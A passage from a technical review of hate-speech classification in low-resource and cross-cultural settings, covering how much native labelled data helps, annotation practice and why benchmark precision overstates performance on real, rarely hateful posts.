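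A different experiment kept each classifier's language fixed and changed where the posts came from. Lee, Jung and Oh (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, trained separate classifiers on Korean, English and Arabic data and machine-translated each test set into the other two languages. On posts originally written in their own language, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.87 and missed 18% to 39% of hateful posts. On posts translated from the other languages, F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.60, and the classifiers missed 76% to 91% of hateful posts.

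Some of the misses seem to depend on local knowledge. For example, Korean annotators labelled as hate a demand that supporters of gender equality accept conscription for women, but the English classifier missed the translated version. But the Arabic classifier caught none of the Korean hate against LGBTQ+ people, probably because its training data contained no anti-LGBTQ+ posts.

But culture wasn't the only thing that changed. Lee and colleagues automatically filtered out poor translations, but only about 70% of the remaining ones they checked conveyed the original meaning properly. The three datasets also follow different labelling rules. About 11% of the Arabic test posts were hateful before filtering, compared with 41% of the English ones. If the Arabic training data had a similarly low share, a classifier trained on it would have learned to flag few posts as hateful.

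The clearest evidence that culture affects labels comes from *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), in which people in several countries labelled the same untranslated English posts. Any two groups of people disagree about some posts, so the researchers also measured agreement between randomly formed groups of annotators. Annotators from closely related countries agreed more than the random groups did, and those from culturally distant countries agreed less. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others. A classifier that matches one country's labels must therefore make some errors when judged by another's, even when both countries use English.

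### Does explicit abuse transfer better?

Bokaei and colleagues found examples suggesting that openly stated hate transfers between languages more easily than hate that relies on cultural references or sarcasm. A Persian-trained classifier recognised a French death wish that called its target a "filthy race", and a Spanish-trained one caught openly misogynistic insults in Chinese. But the Spanish-trained classifier missed a Chinese post that disparaged women through a story about an eighth-century emperor. A Korean-trained classifier did much better with such references. An Urdu-trained classifier missed Bengali sarcasm that a Bengali-trained one caught. These are selected examples, though, and the researchers didn't count how often each kind of hate transferred.

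*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) is a set of functional tests in ten languages. Native-speaking experts wrote the cases under a single definition of hate, so the labelling rules are the same in every language. The researchers tested a version of XLM-R with extra pre-training on tweets, fine-tuned on hate-speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The table shows the percentage of cases the model classified correctly in two of those three languages and in three others.

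| Type of case | Correct label | Italian | Portuguese | Mandarin | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation | Hate | 95 | 91 | 98 | 93 | 83 |
| Implicit derogation | Hate | 62 | 76 | 52 | 75 | 85 |
| Slurs | Hate | 52 | 77 | 71 | 77 | 64 |
| Hateful statement, negated | Not hate | 34 | 19 | 44 | 18 | 10 |
| Positive statement about a group | Not hate | 81 | 67 | 76 | 48 | 40 |
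| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hate | 38 | 22 | 44 | 10 | 17 |

Implicit hate is harder to recognise than explicit dehumanisation, but it was no harder in new languages than in the training languages. The classifier recognised about 68% of implicit derogation in both the three training languages and the seven others. For explicit dehumanisation, it recognised 90% in the training languages and 91% in the others. Arabic and Hindi raise the implicit average because the classifier flags too much in those languages, even sentences that praise a group. Without those two languages, the average is 64%. The classifier also often missed slurs, although they are explicit, especially in Spanish, where it recognised only 43%.

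Accuracy fell more on harmless text. The classifier correctly passed about 73% of positive statements about protected groups in the training languages and 58% in the others. In *XHATE-999* the new errors were mostly missed abuse, so moving a classifier to another language can increase either kind of error. Comparisons between languages are approximate here because the experts adapted the cases to each language instead of translating them literally.

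The suite also isolates the effect of the target, because many sentences are identical except for the group they name. In French, the classifier, which was trained without labelled French, had a macro F1 of 71 on sentences about women and 56 on the same sentences about gay people. A single score for French would not show this 15-point difference, which depends only on the group named.

Larger models have some of the same weaknesses. *SEAHateCheck* prompted 12 language models with tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the protected groups, partly by using each country's laws. Most models recognised threats, slurs and hateful profanity well. They did worst on posts that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and also struggled with negation and implicit hate. Average F1 across the models was highest in Vietnamese (78) and lowest in Tagalog (67). These results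 don't support the paper's introduction, which names Vietnamese as a weak point.

Scores also depended on which groups the test cases targeted. On cases written by a language model, average F1 was between 0.70 and 0.78 for hate based on religion or ethnicity, but often below 0.60 for hate against disabled people or people living with HIV. *SEAHateCheck* includes people living with HIV as a protected group for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers for Thailand. *Multilingual HateCheck* lists neither group among its protected traits.

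Fine-tuning on labelled posts in the target language didn't always help. The developers fine-tuned nine of the models on social-media data that included 5,000 labelled Indonesian posts. Six of the nine scored lower on the Indonesian tests afterwards, while eight improved on the Tagalog tests. The developers attribute the Indonesian losses to label balance, since only 29% of the Indonesian posts were hateful, compared with half of the Tagalog posts.

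## How much native annotated data closes the gap?

A few hundred native examples give a classifier most of the improvement it would get from 2,000, when it is tested on posts from the same collection. Each additional post helps less, and posts from a narrow source can make the classifier worse at recognising other kinds of hate. Röttger and colleagues showed both effects in 2022, using samples smaller than the 3,000 tweets used to build the best Ukrainian classifier. Later studies have reused their datasets and sample sizes.

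### Five languages, 10 to 2,000 tweets

For each of five languages, the researchers took one collection of tweets labelled for hate and drew random samples of 12 sizes, from 10 to 2,000 tweets. They drew ten samples of each size, because results from small samples depend heavily on which tweets are chosen. They fine-tuned encoders on every sample and tested them on 2,000 other tweets from the same collection, or 1,000 for Arabic.

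In each language they compared an encoder built for that language with XLM-T, which is XLM-R further pre-trained on 198 million tweets. In some runs they first fine-tuned XLM-T on 20,000 English examples from one of three datasets. The table shows average macro F1 for the single-language encoder, trained only on native tweets, and for XLM-T first fine-tuned on Dynabench, an English set of sentences that people wrote to fool classifiers.

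| Language | Hateful tweets | Native only: 20 | 200 | 2,000 | English first: 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

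With 20 native tweets and no English data, the classifiers learned very little. The Hindi score of 0.47 is what a classifier that never predicts hate would get, and a random sample of 20 Hindi tweets contains only two or three hateful ones. The average score across the five languages rises from 0.46 with 20 tweets to 0.67 with 200 and 0.74 with 2,000, so most of the gain comes from the first 180 added tweets.

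English data helped most where native data were scarcest, adding 13 points with 20 native tweets and about one point with 200. With 2,000, the single-language encoder was slightly ahead. In Portuguese, 100 native tweets after English training gave the same score as 300 without it. The choice of English dataset also mattered. With 20 Arabic tweets, XLM-T scored 0.61 after training on ordinary English tweets and 0.52 after training on Dynabench.

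The sample sizes don't include all the labelled tweets the researchers used. They used another 500, or 300 in Arabic, to pick the best of five rounds of training, so a classifier "trained on 20 tweets" usually depended on 520. All five languages also have plenty of raw text, and the curve could look quite different in languages with less, such as Oromo or Twi.

### Reading the Spanish curves

Röttger and colleagues fitted a line to each set of scores, using the natural logarithm of the number of native tweets, *N*. For Spanish, the lines are:

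Native only: F1 = 0.288 + 0.079 ln *N*
English first: F1 = 0.554 + 0.036 ln *N*

The two lines meet where ln *N* = (0.554 − 0.288) / (0.079 − 0.036). The unrounded coefficients give ln *N* = 6.21, or about 500 tweets, where both lines predict 0.78. The measured averages cross earlier, between 200 tweets, where English training is ahead by 0.75 to 0.72, and 300 tweets, where it is behind by 0.76 to 0.77.

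The difference arises because the native-only scores level off faster than the line does. The line predicts 0.89 at 2,000 tweets, where the classifiers scored 0.84, and it would predict a perfect score at about 8,000. The first number in each equation is the predicted score at *N* = 1, which is below the experiment's smallest sample of ten. The paper treats this number as the expected score with no native data, but the formula can't give a score at zero because ln 0 is undefined.

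The slope of the native-only line is 0.079/*N*, where *N* is the number of annotated native tweets, so one more tweet adds about 0.4 points when the developer has 20, 0.04 at 200, and 0.004 at 2,000. Regardless of the starting number, each doubling adds 5.5 points without English training and 2.5 with it.

Under the fitted curve, the gain per tweet halves only when the sample doubles, so a large second round of labelling can still be worthwhile. The paper calls this an exponential decline in benefits, but an exponential decline would be much steeper. If the gain per tweet halved with every 100 tweets, it would be about a thousand times smaller after 1,000. The number of tweets needed does grow exponentially as the score rises. Each further point takes about 13% more tweets, or roughly 27 more at 200 and 270 more at 2,000.

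The last three rows of the regression table for the single-language encoders are also mislabelled. The row labelled Hindi fits the Arabic scores, the row labelled Arabic fits the Italian ones, and the row labelled Italian fits the Hindi ones. According to the printed table, doubling the Italian data adds only 2.0 points, but the Italian scores give a gain of 6.0. The XLM-T tables have the same error, except the one for the version trained on Dynabench.

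### When more native data did harm

Röttger and colleagues also tested every classifier on Multilingual HateCheck, which was not used to train any of them. In Hindi and Arabic, scores on the two test sets moved in opposite directions as the native sample grew. The table shows the scores for XLM-T models first trained on English data from Dynabench.

| Native tweets | Hindi, same collection | Hindi HateCheck | Arabic, same collection | Arabic HateCheck |
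|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

With 2,000 native tweets, the classifier's score on these HateCheck suites was approaching 0.23, which is the score of a program that never predicts hate. A developer who tested only on the original collection, however, would have seen steady improvement.

Narrow sampling probably explains part of the collapse. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords related to hatred between Muslim sects. A classifier can score well on such data by learning which political or sectarian words accompany hate, but that helps little with HateCheck's sentences about seven different groups. Training on the tweets can also overwrite what the classifier learned from English, as few-shot adaptation did in Ren and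 colleagues' experiment.

Class imbalance can produce the same result. Suppose a post's wording is four times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. A well-calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of each would give the post an 80% chance of being hateful. After training on the Hindi tweets, the classifier would start from odds of 12.3 to 87.7 that a post is hateful. Multiplying those odds by four gives 0.56 to 1, or a 36% chance, so it would label the same post harmless. About 70% of the HateCheck cases are hateful, so this caution causes far more errors there than on the Hindi tweets.

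The experiment can't separate the effect of narrow data from that of class imbalance, because the two collections the researchers describe as narrow also have the lowest shares of hate. In the other three languages, the same classifier's HateCheck score fell by at most six points. Repeating the Hindi runs with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets would show how much of the collapse comes from imbalance.

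Larger models may have this problem too. Fine-tuning in *SEAHateCheck* raised every model's precision but lowered performance in Indonesian, Malay and Thai, which would be consistent with the models becoming less likely to flag any text.

The HateCheck scores may also overstate the benefit of training on Dynabench, because people wrote the sentences in both datasets to be difficult for classifiers. With ten native Arabic tweets, XLM-T scored 0.67 on HateCheck after training on Dynabench but 0.51 after training on ordinary English tweets.

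Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) and found the same collapse. Their scores on held-out tweets were two points lower on average, but the difference was much larger for some small training samples. With 200 Portuguese tweets and no English data, XLM-T scored 0.52 in their runs and 0.67 in the original ones. When it was first trained on Dynabench, it scored 0.68 in their runs and 0.70 in the original ones. English training therefore seems to make scores from small samples both higher and more predictable.

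### Turning the label into an inference question

Goldzycher and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of native labels needed by starting from natural language inference, a task that already has training data in many languages. They fine-tuned XLM-T to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then presented every post as a premise with the hypothesis "This text is hate speech." The correct answer is "entailment" if the post is hateful and "contradiction" otherwise. Fine-tuning on the native labels then adapts what the encoder has already learned about inference.

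This worked much better than fine-tuning XLM-T on a small native sample alone. It helped even in Portuguese and Italian, which were not in the inference data, though related languages were. But when results were averaged over Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, 20,000 English hate-speech examples helped more in every comparison. Using both gave small improvements with 0 or 20 native examples, and no improvement with more.

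The format lets a developer add hypotheses without new labels. For example, the classifier can check whether the text is about a protected group, and the system can reject a "hate" label if it isn't. Other checks detect reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hate to condemn it. These checks clearly helped some classifiers on HateCheck but mostly lowered scores on real tweets. This is unsurprising, since earlier work had designed them around errors on the English HateCheck. They may still be useful when a language has a locally targeted group that no English dataset covers.

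### Borrowing similar posts from other languages

A developer can look for individual examples that resemble the native ones instead of choosing one English dataset. In *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) gathered about 266,000 labelled posts from 14 datasets, two-thirds of them in English. They used a multilingual encoder to turn each post into 1,024 numbers, then found the posts whose numbers were closest to those of each native training post, excluding posts in the target language. After removing duplicates, they added the retrieved posts and their labels to the native sample and fine-tuned XLM-T on the combined set.

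The test covered eight languages, the original five plus French, German and Turkish. The table shows macro F1 out of 100, averaged over all eight.

| Native posts | Native only | With 2,000 retrieved posts | After 20,000 English examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| 2,000 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 71.2 |

Retrieval scored about as well as Röttger and colleagues' method while using a tenth as many borrowed examples. The comparison also favours the English column, which reports the best of three datasets. A developer using retrieval doesn't have to guess which dataset will work. As with English training, though, retrieval helped a lot only when there were very few native posts.

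Ghorbanpour and colleagues report that scores peak at around 2,000 retrieved posts and then decline. Some of that decline may come from failed training runs. When the Italian classifier used 20,000 retrieved posts, it scored 73 with 200 native posts, 66 with 500 and 77 with 2,000. One failed run out of five would be enough to cause the dip at 500.

In the four languages for which the paper compares them in full, retrieving only English posts gave average scores within about one point of the multilingual search. The collection contained few posts in most related languages, so those languages could still be better sources than English. Filtering out near-identical posts made little difference in most languages. The test posts in the main comparisons come from the same collections as the native examples, so the results don't show whether retrieved posts would prevent a sharp drop in performance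 on HateCheck.

### Choosing which posts to label

When hate is rare, random sampling wastes labels. If 5% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 200 has only about ten abusive ones. Active learning instead uses the classifier's uncertainty to choose which posts people label next.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated annotation using labelled English posts with the labels hidden at first. They fine-tuned a small encoder on 20 posts, chosen partly by keyword, and ran it on a pool of 20,000. They then revealed the labels of the 50 posts with the least certain predictions, retrained the encoder and repeated the process.

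The encoder needed between 170 and 300 labels to reach 90% of the macro F1 it got from all 20,000. On Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, its best score was 0.86 with up to 2,000 labels, compared with 0.81 with all 20,000. The method kept selecting abusive comments, which made the labelled sample more balanced. A developer with all 20,000 labels might have gained as much by rebalancing them. The 90% target is also fairly easy. Here it is 0.73, and a classifier that never predicted abuse would score 0.49.

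A linear classifier with no pre-training needed only 170 to 220 labels on the tweets, which is encouraging for languages that no encoder covers, but it needed 1,570 on a balanced set of Wikipedia comments.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) found no reliable advantage for active learning over random sampling on German TikTok comments. With 530 human labels, four encoders averaged a macro F1 of 0.69 when the comments were chosen at random and 0.71 when they were chosen because the model was uncertain about them. Training on all 3,800 labels gave 0.73. A language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration, and around a fifth of the rest were hostile to immigrants, so even random samples contained plenty of hostile comments. Active learning therefore seems most useful when hateful comments are rare in the pool.

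In a new language, selecting posts the classifier is uncertain about could also miss those it confidently mislabels. If English training has made the classifier confident that a local slur is harmless, this method won't bring up that slur. Including some random posts in every batch, and some containing words that native speakers suggest, would reduce this risk.

### Fine-tuning a language model, or using one as the annotator

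In 2026 work on adapting large language models, "efficient" usually means that training changes few parameters. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. With LoRA, Mistral-7B did as well in Roman Urdu as in Zubair's thesis, but both studies used tens of thousands of labelled comments, so the paper doesn't show how well the model would do with a few hundred. The paper also reports conflicting scores for Falcon-7B, 0.75 in one table and 0.92 in another.

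Most of the evidence on how language models perform with few labels comes from prompting. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding examples to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's F1 in Roman Urdu from 0.56 to 0.67. Results can vary greatly with the choice of examples. In *SMARTER* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5-chat sorted implicit English hate into six types, using 16 examples of each, and its macro F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 over three random draws of the examples. A developer who tests only one draw can therefore easily mistake the effect of a lucky draw for that of a good prompt.

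The number of categories also affects how many labels are enough. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested a different task, finding personal data in text. In French, German and Spanish, XLM-R fine-tuned on 100 examples beat OpenAI's specialised model used without further training. But on a similar dataset, 100 examples gave an F1 of 0.89 for finding personal data of any kind and 0.36 for sorting it into 17 types, because each type had only about six examples. A developer with 100 labelled posts should probably start with "hateful" and "not hateful" and add finer categories later.

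A language model can also supply the training labels. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the same 3,800 comments that people had labelled. Encoders trained on its labels averaged 0.74, compared with 0.73 for those trained on the human labels. Training on GPT-5.2's labels for 24,774 comments raised the average to 0.75. Those 24,774 labels cost $28, and the researchers put the cost of the 3,800 human labels at $316.

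German is a favourable case, however. A model that doesn't recognise a slur in Tigrinya would label posts containing it as harmless, and the encoder would learn the same mistake. A language model that filters posts before annotation could also remove posts containing such slurs, so human annotators would never see them. Hakimi and colleagues checked 500 of the comments their filter had removed and found no mistakes, but they used GPT-5.2 for the check.

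The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels also made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would therefore catch fewer of their mistakes.

Combining several models doesn't remove the need for human judgement. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) had four open models label 240,647 web texts in German, English and Vietnamese (fewer than 3% were in Vietnamese). Between 3,122 and 4,717 texts counted as hateful, depending on how the researchers combined the models' answers. Only native labels could show which total was closer to the truth.

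### What makes a small sample good

Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling a small batch first, measuring the improvement and deciding whether to continue. They also advise collecting posts from several platforms and a varied set of users, using a wider range of keywords. If doubling the sample adds only a point or so, posts from a new source will probably help more than additional posts from the same source.

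Clear questions can improve labels as much as careful recruitment does. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked German speakers whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was only 0.18. They then asked two separate questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, on a slightly different scale. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question.

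This kind of disagreement is not always a mistake. An expert who labelled 120 of the comments matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another, which supports using the majority label. But a majority vote hides the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 decision. *HarmPot* (2024), a dataset about text that could lead to offline harm, was released with every annotator's labels, and its developers chose not to push for agreement where there was none.

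If a developer can collect 600 judgements and each annotator is independently right 80% of the time, three judgements per post would give 200 posts with about 90% of the majority labels correct, while one per post would give 600 posts with 80% correct. Tripling the sample adds about nine points on the native-only Spanish curve and four after English training, although noisier labels would reduce that gain somewhat. Hakimi and colleagues used single judgements for the training posts and three to six for the test posts. This makes sense because a wrong test label directly distorts the measured score, while training averages out some of the errors.

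Annotators' pay varies widely. *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, paid annotators between $5 and $24 an hour after deductions, depending on their country, education and experience. *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language-model project, paid 30 Canadian dollars. Many datasets don't report pay. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only five works that reported paying annotators and two that mentioned emotional support.

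Labelling toxic text can be distressing. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) asked annotators how it affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without toxic text. Based on each person's most negative answer, 30% said it affected them "much more" and 32% "a bit more". These percentages are consistent with a group of only 53 people, and the first survey came after 100 annotations, so it missed anyone who quit before then.

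*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier research on how frequent exposure affects hate-speech annotators, so the usual safeguards are based largely on judgement. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours a day, with regular breaks and meetings. The Aya project allowed four hours and let annotators opt out of harmful material at any time. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) suggests sharing difficult material across a team so that a few people don't have to handle all of it.

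*HarmPot* set the strictest limit, 200 texts per annotator per week, and provided counselling and a compulsory weekly meeting. It avoided crowdsourcing to keep these measures in place. At that pace, six annotators would need five weeks to give 2,000 posts three judgements each. In a small language community, the number of suitable annotators may limit the sample more than the budget does.

### Training labels or test labels?

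Good evaluation data can cost more to label than a larger training set. Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of labelling their 3,800 training comments at $316, a figure they reached by spreading their total of $416 evenly over 5,000 comments. But each training comment received one judgement, while the 1,200 comments set aside for development and testing received between three and six each. Splitting the total according to the hours and judgements they report gives about $165 for the training labels and $250 for the others. The human training labels were therefore cheaper than the published comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests, though still far more expensive than the model's.

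A test set needs enough hateful posts to measure recall. If the true recall is 75%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 50 hateful posts and six with 200. When 12% of posts are hateful, as in the Hindi collection, finding 200 requires labelling about 1,600 posts. Searching for posts that are likely to be hateful would be faster, but the resulting test set could no longer be used to measure how many of the system's flags are false alarms in ordinary use.

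A developer who can afford 1,000 native labels should usually put the first few hundred into a test set, the next 200 or so into training, and the rest wherever the need is greater. In Röttger and colleagues' five languages, increasing the training sample from 200 to 1,000 tweets improved macro F1 by about three points on average for models first trained on English data from Dynabench. Using those 800 extra labels for testing could be worth more, because the choice between translation, prompting and a fine-tuned encoder often changes the score by ten points or more, and the best choice differs between languages.

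Cross-validation lets a developer use the same labels for both training and testing. The developer splits the posts into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. This works for a random sample. Posts chosen by active learning are unusually difficult and contain a disproportionate amount of hate, so scores on them are a poor guide to performance on ordinary posts. Cross-validation also can't reveal the kind of failure seen in Hindi and Arabic, because every part comes from the same collection. To detect that failure, the developer has to use some of the test labels on posts from another source.

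## Do benchmark scores show how a classifier will do on real posts?

Benchmark scores can help a developer choose between classifiers, but they usually overstate the share of a classifier's flags that will be correct on ordinary posts. One of the best classifiers for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 83% on held-out tweets from its own training collection and 34% on random tweets. Much of that drop follows mathematically from hate being more than a hundred times rarer in the random tweets. Benchmarks also leave out much of the hate that people post.

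### How a test can mislead

A translated test can hide label drift and missing local slurs in translated training data, because the test may have the same faults. Translated tests also influence which languages seem ready for new benchmarks. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) graded African languages partly by models' scores on tests built from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, but a model can score well on these tests without knowing any insults.

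Choosing posts by keyword, as researchers did for one of the Ukrainian datasets, favours classifiers that recognise the keywords. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) gathered some of their Nigerian tweets using 89 words linked to hate and 45 words for groups it often targets. They also labelled a random sample, and about 94% of the hateful tweets in it contained none of those words.

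Many tests also contain a far higher share of hateful posts than real traffic. About 31% of posts in English hate-speech datasets are hateful, compared with 0.16% of the random Nigerian tweets. Researchers have good reason to seek out hateful posts, since labelling 30,000 random tweets turned up only 49 hateful ones.

### What happens when hate is rare

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 posts are hateful, it flags 450 hateful posts and 25 non-hateful ones, for a precision of 95%. If only ten are hateful, it flags nine of them and about 50 non-hateful posts, and precision falls to 15%.

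In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Hateful share of posts | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.16% | 3% |

The classifier distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones equally well in every row. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could wrongly flag at most 0.9% of harmless posts when 1% of all posts are hateful, and at most about one in 700 when 0.16% are.

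Most tests are too small to measure such a low rate. The crowd-labelled Ukrainian test has 500 harmless tweets, and the classifier that scored 0.99 on it made about ten errors in total. If half of those were false alarms, it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tweets. In traffic where one tweet in a hundred is toxic, about half its flags would then be wrong.

Precision would be higher on posts that users have reported, because abuse is more common among them. A developer therefore needs to know where in a moderation system the classifier will run before deciding whether a test set has a realistic share of hateful posts.

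### Random tweets from Nigeria

Tonneau and colleagues started from 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. Most of the tweets are in English, with smaller numbers in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa and Yoruba. The four annotators came from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and each labelled tweet was read by three of them.

The training data and the first test, a conventional held-out set, came from about 4,000 tweets chosen by keyword or by a classifier's scores. The second test used tweets that the various classifiers had given high hate scores. The third used the 30,000 random tweets.

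The results are average precision scores, which average a classifier's precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Scoring posts at random would give an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, shown in the first row.

| | Held-out tweets | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful tweets | about 28% | 50% | 0.16% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |
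| Perspective API | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T, American training data | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T, Nigerian training data | 79.0% | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T, Nigerian training data | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |

NaijaXLM-T is XLM-R with extra pre-training on the 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. The held-out score for the American training data comes from posts in that same dataset, so the share of hateful posts behind that score differs from the share shown.

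The two versions of XLM-T have similar held-out scores. On random Nigerian tweets, the version trained on Nigerian data scored 22.5% and the version trained on American data scored 0.6%. The rarity of hateful tweets can't explain this gap, because both were tested on the same tweets. The American-trained version gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one word in the phrase looks like an antisemitic slur in English.

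The held-out test was still useful for comparing classifiers trained on the same Nigerian data, since they ranked in much the same order on all three tests. But it was a poor predictor of how often their flags would be right.

A classifier can also rank tweets well despite a low average precision on rare hate. NaijaXLM-T's 33.7% is about 200 times what random scores would give, while its 83.4% on the held-out tweets is only about three times what random scores would give there. Moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would see about 60% of the hateful ones, although only about one in ten of the tweets they read would be hateful. For Nigerian Twitter, that would mean about 9,200 reviews a day, which a small team could handle. Reaching 76% of the hateful tweets would take ten times as many reviews.

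Automatic removal would work much worse, because no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%. These figures are rough because the random sample had only 49 hateful tweets. The 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Eight languages on one day

Several of the same researchers then repeated the exercise with *HateDay*, a set of 240,000 random tweets posted on 21 September 2022. It has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Across the classifiers they tried, average precision was 87.2% on functional tests, 40% on existing hate-speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows Perspective's results by language.

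| Language | Functional tests | Existing datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | – | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish (unsupported) | – | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The fall from 87.2% to 9.4% makes the classifiers look worse at recognising hate than they are. About 70% of the functional test cases are hateful, so a classifier that assigned scores at random would get about 70% on them. On the random tweets, it would get about 0.7%. However, the 9.4% is a realistic measure of how many false alarms a moderator would face.

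Existing datasets can also lead a developer to choose the wrong classifier. In Indonesian, the best open-source classifier scored 90.2% on existing datasets, compared with 65.5% for Perspective. On random tweets, it scored 3.5% and Perspective scored 11.1%. The open-source classifier had probably trained on some of the collections that supplied the benchmark.

The score of the best classifier in each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Differences in how rare hateful posts are may explain part of this gap, and part of the gap between India (42.9%) and Kenya (9.1%). About 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan ones, and the Kenyan score is based on just 31 hateful tweets.

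Insults that target no group caused many of the false alarms. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores, and in Portuguese such offensive tweets were 19 times as common as hateful ones. Some harmless tweets with high scores quoted other people's hateful remarks. Among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, attacks over politics were over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples.

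Classifiers did better where the targets in existing datasets matched the groups that people actually attack. Average precision had a correlation of 0.76 with this match, but no significant correlation with the number of labelled posts. Twelve samples can't establish a cause, but the result suggests that developers should check which targets a dataset covers before collecting more similar data.

How rare hate is also depends on how it is defined. *HateDay* counts attacks over politics as hate, and they make up about two-thirds of the 1.0% of German tweets it labels hateful. For their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues labelled tweets from the same day under Twitter's own policy, which didn't protect political groups, and found that 0.25% of German tweets were hateful. If a classifier's recall and false-alarm rate stayed at 90% and 5%, the narrower definition alone would reduce its precision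 from 15% to 4%.

### Checking a dataset one language at a time

The documentation for a multilingual collection may describe its quality only as a whole. In August 2026, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. It assessed each language within a resource separately, which gave seven portions in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One of the Hausa portions is a dataset that its developers announced but never released.

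Descriptions of two resources implied that native speakers had written the Hausa text, but the auditors traced it to English. TukaBench's creators wrote their prompts in English, machine-translated them and had native speakers correct the result. For UbuntuGuard, which contains safety policies and conversations, experts wrote only the English starting material. Both resources' papers explain how the text was made, so a developer can avoid the mistake by reading them.

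Only six of the 25 portions came with a figure for agreement between annotators in that language, ranging from 0.13 for a Kenyan collection to 0.75 for the Hausa part of AfriHate. Several of the others are lists of prompts rather than labelled posts, so missing figures matter less for them. Where native speakers barely agree on the labels, as in the Kenyan collection, a classifier's score against those labels means little.

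UbuntuGuard set a minimum score of 70 for the estimated quality of its translations but released the Hausa policies, which scored 66.37. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa conversations 93.31, so the weakness was specific to translating formal documents into Hausa. One native speaker checked 20 examples in each language, too few to show how reliable the automatic scores were.

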